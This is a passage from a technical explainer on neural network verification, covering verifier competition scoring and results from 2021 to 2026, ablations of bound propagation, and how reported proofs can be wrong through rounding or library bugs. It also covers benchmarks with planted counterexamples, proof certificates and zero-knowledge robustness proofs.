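$$\sum_b 100 \cdot \frac{P_b}{\text{most points any tool collected on } b}$$

Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, whatever its size. In 2026, a set of control-system networks called cersyve had 12 problems, while a set of sentence classifiers called safeNLP had 1,080. If the best tool solves all the problems in both, each cersyve problem a tool solves adds 8.3 points to its score, and each safeNLP problem adds 0.09. So a tool can solve fewer problems than another and still rank higher.

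Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on them. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The rest enter a separately scored extended track if they get at least one vote.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

α,β-CROWN finished first in every edition from 2021 to 2026. The ETH tools were among its stronger rivals at first. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, lists both ERAN and MN-BaB among the tools that reached the top five in 2021 or 2022. König's reanalysis of the 2022 results gives α,β-CROWN 951 solved problems and MN-BaB 812, more than any of the other tools in the analysis. VeriNet, a verifier that uses symbolic intervals, came next with 754.

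Neither ETH tool appears in the 2025 or 2026 rankings. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and Ladner and colleagues report these regular-track scores for the top three:

| Place | Tool | Score | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 97.7% |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 94.9% |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 75.6% |

The maximum is 2,400, because the track had 24 benchmarks. Across both tracks, the networks ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million. Some of the smallest encode logic puzzles to test the verifiers themselves. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters, the Tiny ImageNet classifier has 3.6 million, and some networks with only two inputs have up to 67 million.

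ERAN did not enter this contest, and its score on these benchmarks would depend heavily on which networks its software could load. Verifiers that use methods like ERAN's did well. PyRAT, an abstract interpreter, uses several zonotope domains, and CORA, which finished sixth, propagates zonotopes on a GPU. By 2025 the nnenum verifier had also added a form of bound propagation that its team compares to both DeepPoly and CROWN.

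### Vibecheck

The runner-up in 2026 was a new program, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets (polyhedra carried through affine maps), mixed-integer programming and slopes optimised as in α-CROWN. It splits hard problems into cases on a GPU, using a procedure that the team describes as "maybe new".

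Vibecheck finished 65.4 points behind α,β-CROWN, less than one benchmark is worth, although α,β-CROWN had been in development for more than five years. Vibecheck's two developers could start from published methods, and they already had experience in the field. Both also work on nnenum, which came eleventh in the same competition using only CPUs. Vibecheck's score suggests that the ideas behind these verifiers are now easy to reimplement, at least for people who can tell whether the result is right.

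Vibecheck combines zonotopes with α-CROWN's slope tuning, so its place in the ranking can't be credited to either family.

### How much do simple bounds prove on their own?

Konstantin Kaulen entered a minimal verifier, SuperSimple, in the 2026 competition. It first searches for a counterexample with PGD. If that fails, it runs CROWN and then α-CROWN from the auto_LiRPA library, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It never splits a problem into cases. Kaulen wanted a baseline that people without specialist knowledge could run, and a way to spot benchmarks that had become so easy that they no longer separated good verifiers from ordinary ones.

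SuperSimple proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Bounds without splitting were therefore enough for about 27% as many proofs. That is a rough estimate of what the rest of α,β-CROWN contributes, for several reasons:

- SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU, so α-CROWN had time for fewer optimisation steps on large networks.
- A missing proof may mean that the bounds were too loose, but it may also mean that the program timed out or couldn't process the network. SuperSimple entered all the benchmarks, but entering a benchmark doesn't guarantee usable results on it.
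- α,β-CROWN adds more than splitting. It also uses cutting planes, mixed-integer programming and settings chosen for each benchmark.
- Large benchmarks dominate a raw count of proofs, unlike the official score.

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner version of this experiment in 2021, with the same 200 images for every method. The table gives verified accuracy for four of their seven networks. The fourth column adds splitting to tuned slopes but leaves out the β multipliers:

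| Network | CROWN | Tuned slopes | Tuned slopes and splitting | β-CROWN | PRIMA | Limit from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% | 70.5% | 44.5% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 21.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 38.0% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% | 25.0% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 37.5% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5% | 42.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

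Tuned slopes alone gave 20% to 91% of β-CROWN's verified accuracy, depending on the network. Splitting made by far the largest difference on the MNIST network. On the last network, plain CROWN already came within 8 points of the limit, so no method could gain much. SuperSimple's 27% is near the bottom of this range, which is plausible for a competition whose organisers and participants want problems that challenge the leading tools.

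PRIMA proves more than tuned slopes alone on all four networks, without a full search over cases. Its joint constraints and partial mixed-integer encoding recover much of what single-neuron bounds lose. On CNN-A-Mix, PRIMA also proves more than splitting with tuned slopes, and falls behind only when β is added.

The same experiment included linear programs that used the hidden-layer bounds from tuned slopes. These programs verified the same share of images as tuned slopes on all seven networks but took 15 to 360 times as long. This agrees with the theoretical result that the best slopes match the triangle linear program.

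### Does tuning decide the ranking?

Competition teams know the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. Kaulen and colleagues note that participants had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. This stops teams from tuning to particular test images, but not to particular networks. A tool that hasn't been tuned to a user's network may do worse on it than the ranking suggests.

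Tuning isn't essential for a high place in the competition. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, needs no tuning and ran with the same settings on every benchmark, according to its developers. It finished second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, ahead of several tools that choose a different procedure for each benchmark. It is harder to say how much tuning adds to α,β-CROWN's score, because the competition doesn't rerun tools with their default settings.

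König did test tools that way, with 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from public repositories and 100 images for each. The main analysis used ε = 0.012 and a limit of one hour per problem. ERAN itself was not in the test, because König treats MN-BaB as its successor. The third GPU tool was BaDNB, a branch-and-bound verifier that reached third place in 2021 as part of the OVAL framework. On ReLU networks without max pooling, the three tools solved these numbers of problems:

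| | α,β-CROWN | MN-BaB | BaDNB | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,500 problems | 2,247 | 2,103 | 1,188 | 2,308 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 problems | 1,828 | 1,639 | 2,332 | 2,364 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most on MNIST but came second on CIFAR-10, by a wide margin. The order stayed the same when König added up the results for nine values of ε from 0.004 to 0.04.

These counts include counterexamples, which make up 2,262 of the 2,364 solved CIFAR-10 problems. BaDNB therefore leads there mostly because it finds more counterexamples. König also counted proofs separately. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB had 86 proofs, α,β-CROWN 61 and MN-BaB 16. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN had 2,143, MN-BaB 2,025 and BaDNB 1,072.

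### Do different verifiers solve different problems?

König concludes that the leading tools strongly complement each other and that no single algorithm represents the state of the art. One measure behind this conclusion is a tool's marginal contribution, the number of problems that only that tool solved. On the MNIST problems above, MN-BaB alone solved 18, BaDNB 8 and α,β-CROWN none. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB alone solved 250, MN-BaB 20 and α,β-CROWN 7.

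A tool with a marginal contribution of zero can still be useful. Without α,β-CROWN, a user would need both of the other tools to solve the same MNIST problems. But running all three brings only a modest gain of 61 MNIST problems over α,β-CROWN alone and 32 CIFAR-10 problems over BaDNB alone. For these GPU tools, choosing the right one for the dataset mattered more than combining them.

Some of the differences come from software problems rather than the quality of the bounds. BaDNB did poorly on MNIST largely because it couldn't process many of the networks. On CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB both returned errors, most of them without a clear cause. MN-BaB also returned errors on the tanh networks. For someone using a tool as released, these failures matter as much as loose bounds, but they are weak evidence about the underlying methods, and a later release may fix them.

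The CPU tool VeriNet solved 556 of 600 problems with MNIST tanh networks, while α,β-CROWN solved 319. König also compared the tools at equal cost, cutting the GPU machine's time limit from an hour to about 77 seconds because it cost about 47 times as much per hour. α,β-CROWN still solved 2,245 of the MNIST ReLU problems, two fewer than with the full hour. However, the solver-based CPU tool Marabou had the largest marginal contribution on these networks across all nine values of ε.

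In König's reanalysis of the 2022 competition results, by contrast, α,β-CROWN was the only GPU tool that solved problems every other GPU tool missed. Marabou was again the main exception, solving 36 problems on convolutional and residual networks that no other tool solved, compared with 15 for α,β-CROWN.

König attributes the contrast mainly to the choice of networks, since the competition had only 17 for local robustness. The developers' preparation could explain it equally well. A team that sees the benchmarks beforehand can fix the kind of errors that kept α,β-CROWN from solving some problems in König's test. The 79 networks are also biased, because 60 come from ERAN's own collection, and most are small by the standards of the 2026 competition.

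## Can a reported proof be wrong?

A reported proof can be wrong for two reasons. The theorems behind these verifiers hold for real numbers, but the programs compute with rounded ones. The programs can also contain bugs. One bug in a shared library led both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to report false proofs.

### Rounding errors

Single precision, the common 32-bit number format, keeps 24 binary digits of each number. From 16,777,216 (which is $2^{24}$) up to twice that, it can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216. Suppose a margin is

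$$16{,}777{,}216 - (16{,}777{,}216 + 1) + 0.5$$

The true margin is −0.5, so the rival class scores higher. A program that computes the bracket first gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and reports a positive margin.

Networks rarely contain numbers this large, but the same error occurs at every scale. Dividing all the numbers in the example by $2^{24}$ gives a margin of about −0.00000003, which rounding makes positive. Rounding therefore matters mainly when the margin is very close to zero or when large terms cancel.

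Rounding also affects the network itself. As with GPUPoly's sums, the result can depend on the order of the additions, which differs between machines, so the same trained network can have slightly different margins on each one. A proof about real arithmetic doesn't strictly cover any of these versions.

In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard exploited this gap to find misclassified images inside regions that a complete verifier had declared robust. Dániel Zombori and colleagues then designed networks with weights chosen so that rounding hides a backdoor from such a verifier.

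DeepPoly avoids false proofs of this kind by computing with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The bracket becomes [16,777,216, 16,777,218]. Subtracting this interval from 16,777,216 gives [−2, 0], and adding 0.5 gives [−1.5, 0.5]. The lower end is negative, so the result is "unknown".

Falling back on a neuron's concrete bounds when a coefficient's sign is uncertain usually loosens the result very little. For a coefficient in [−0.00000001, 0.00000001] and a neuron with bounds [0, 2], it lowers the result by at most 0.00000002.

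This protection against rounding doesn't cover the linear and mixed-integer solver that RefineZono and RefinePoly call, according to the documentation for ETH Zurich's *ERAN*. RefinePoly is the option that runs PRIMA. ERAN's complete mode also depends on a mixed-integer solver, so the exception presumably applies there too. ERAN's strongest results therefore have the least protection against rounding.

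α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, but neither gives a strict guarantee. It relies on ordinary PyTorch operations, which round to the nearest number instead of outwards, so its guarantees, like Luna's, hold only up to rounding. Relative rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are about 500 million times smaller. The example above would come out right, but the same sum with $2^{53}$ in place of $2^{24}$ would still fail. PyRAT's developers, by contrast, say that their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU.

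### Benchmarks with known answers

A verifier's bugs are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision-transformer benchmarks, and no tool found a counterexample for any of the problems. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves. Verifiers usually run a quick attack before they start computing bounds, so the planted counterexamples had to be hard to find. Otherwise the attack would succeed and the bounding code would never run. The method has four steps:

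1. Choose a random input and a point in the ball around it. Each coordinate of the point differs from the original by at least 98% of ε, which puts the point near a corner.
2. Train the network to give this point the wrong label by a score difference of only about 0.01. Larger differences made the point easier for attacks to find.
3. At the same time, train on adversarial examples so that the network labels the rest of the ball correctly. Training on a new example often undid the effect of earlier ones, so the procedure reuses examples from the last 300 rounds.
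4. Attack the finished network with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each with 5,000 steps, and with a second collection of attacks. Discard every planted problem in which an attack succeeds.

Of 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks, 206 survived. The benchmark also includes problems without planted counterexamples, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT twice, once splitting neurons and once splitting inputs. The table lists the networks on which a verifier reported false proofs:

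| Network | Planted problems | α,β-CROWN, neurons / inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons / inputs | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

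PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false proofs, but neither supports the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of each window's values. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it didn't, auto_LiRPA gave no warning and returned wrong bounds. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The episode also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share a library.

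The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with part of Gurobi, a commercial solver.

Reporting no false proofs on SoundnessBench is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that runs out of time on a problem can't report a false proof of it. On the networks with one convolutional layer, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 45% when splitting neurons, so PyRAT had fewer chances to report a false proof. The benchmark is also better at finding coding errors than rounding errors, because a score difference of 0.01 is far larger than the usual rounding error in such small networks.

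SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, uses logic problems with known answers. It consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them solvable, with between 2 and 100 variables. Each formula is turned into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much like the construction in the NP-hardness proof. For inputs of 0 and 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the formula. The second output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so one exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier is therefore wrong if it reports a proof for any of the 50 solvable formulas or a counterexample for any of the other 50. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright gave the right answer on all 100.

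The competition has its own version of SoundnessBench. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every problem in the 2025 version had a counterexample, so any reported proof was probably caused by a bug. A team that knew this could have avoided penalties by never reporting a proof. Of the 60 problems in the 2026 version, the tools found valid counterexamples for 45, proved 14 and left one undecided.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

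Checking a counterexample only requires running the network on one input, but rounding complicates even this. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the required conditions by less than a small tolerance. Suppose the smallest margin in a ball is 0.00005. The network is robust there, so a proof of robustness would be correct. But a competition with a tolerance of 0.0001 would also accept the input with that margin as a counterexample.

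Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter check for 2026. The input must lie inside the allowed region, with no tolerance. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running trained networks. If the outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If they violate it only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the input still gets full points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised, so contradictory answers can both earn points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in a borderline case may also depend on which program runs the network.

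The results for the regular track include a count of "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | most benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
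| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | image-generating networks |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

This count mixes false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, which are much less serious for someone who relies on the proofs. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made the program write invalid counterexamples, which probably explains most of the 955 cases counted against it.

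α,β-CROWN's one penalty was probably for an invalid counterexample too. It came on the undecided SoundnessBench problem, for which no other tool gave an answer. Under the rules, a reported proof stands unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a proof from α,β-CROWN would have settled the problem.

NeuralSAT's errors are harder to interpret. All eight of its SoundnessBench penalties were on problems for which another tool found a valid counterexample, but the published results don't show whether NeuralSAT reported false proofs or returned invalid counterexamples. If it had answered "unknown" on all 94 problems, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third instead of fourth.

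The count also misses false proofs that no tool refutes. SobolBox reports that a property holds when a search over sampled inputs finds no violation, a method its developer calls unsound. It still received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties.

As in 2023, the vision-transformer benchmark contains almost no problems with known counterexamples. Its designers removed them, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's proofs are false. ACT's result also accounts for most of the 56 points by which α,β-CROWN fell short of the maximum, since 38.5 of them were on this benchmark.

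Comparing a verifier's bounds with values from actual runs of the network can reveal such errors without a counterexample. In the small network, the input (1, 0) gives $x_7 = 2$. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 1.5 for $x_7$, this run would expose the error, even if the final answer were right. ACT includes such a check, but it can only find errors at the inputs it samples.

### Certificates for an independent checker

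A verifier can also output a certificate with enough information for a much simpler program to check the proof. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the proof, so a bug in the search can't make a false proof pass.

Consider the case $x_3 \le 0$ in the proof that $x_7 \le 2$. Here $x_5 = 0$, and the certificate could list three inequalities, each with a multiplier:

| Inequality | Multiplier |
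|---|---|
| $x_6 \le 0.5\,x_4 + 1$ | 1 |
| $x_1 \le 1$ | 0.5 |
| $-x_2 \le 1$ | 0.5 |

The checker multiplies each inequality by its number and adds the results. Since $x_4 = x_1 - x_2$, the input terms cancel and leave $x_6 \le 2$, so $x_7 \le 2$. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that $x_4$ lies in [−2, 2], because the first inequality depends on those bounds.

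Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, so the checker can do all of this exactly. In the rounding example, it would get −0.5 and reject the proof. But it would still check the network as defined in real arithmetic, not as a particular machine runs it.

In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou and reported minimal overhead on collision-avoidance networks. Certificates for large searches need more storage, because each final case needs its own multipliers, which for β-CROWN would be the slopes α and the multipliers β. With 200,000 final cases on the Base network, which has 3,172 ReLUs, storing one 32-bit slope per ReLU and case would take 2.5 gigabytes. This is an upper estimate, since stable neurons need no slope. Checking takes much less computation than the original search, because the checker doesn't have to tune the slopes or choose which neurons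 to split.

Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing certificate method works only with a specific verifier, whereas any verifier can run SoundnessBench. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require certificates.

### Proving a CROWN bound without revealing the weights

An ordinary certificate is useful only to someone who has the network's weights. A hospital might want to prove that its model is robust but be unable to publish the weights because they could reveal information about patients. PANDA, a system by Zhong and colleagues, addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

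The owner and the checker first agree on the network's architecture, the input, ε and the claimed bound. The owner also publishes a commitment to the weights, a cryptographic value that hides them but prevents the owner from substituting others later. The owner then runs CROWN privately and proves that its results are consistent:

- For each affine layer, the owner proves that the new coefficients are the product of the old coefficients and the hidden weight matrix.
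- For each activation, the owner proves that the two lines enclose the function. This is the step that takes four inequalities per neuron.
- To prove that a hidden number lies in a given range, the owner shows that it appears in a public table of all the allowed values.

The computationally heavy search for tangent lines happens outside the proof, which helps keep the running time manageable. The prover's time grows polynomially with the number of neurons. PANDA's five-minute proofs cover networks with 2.9 million parameters, while an earlier zero-knowledge system for fairness, a related property, could handle only about 100.

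These proofs work with whole numbers, so PANDA multiplies each weight by a large scaling factor and rounds it. A network that the owner runs in floating-point arithmetic therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof. PANDA also certifies only what plain CROWN can prove, without splitting into cases. The commitment fixes which weights the proof covers, but a user still needs some assurance that the hospital runs the model with those weights.
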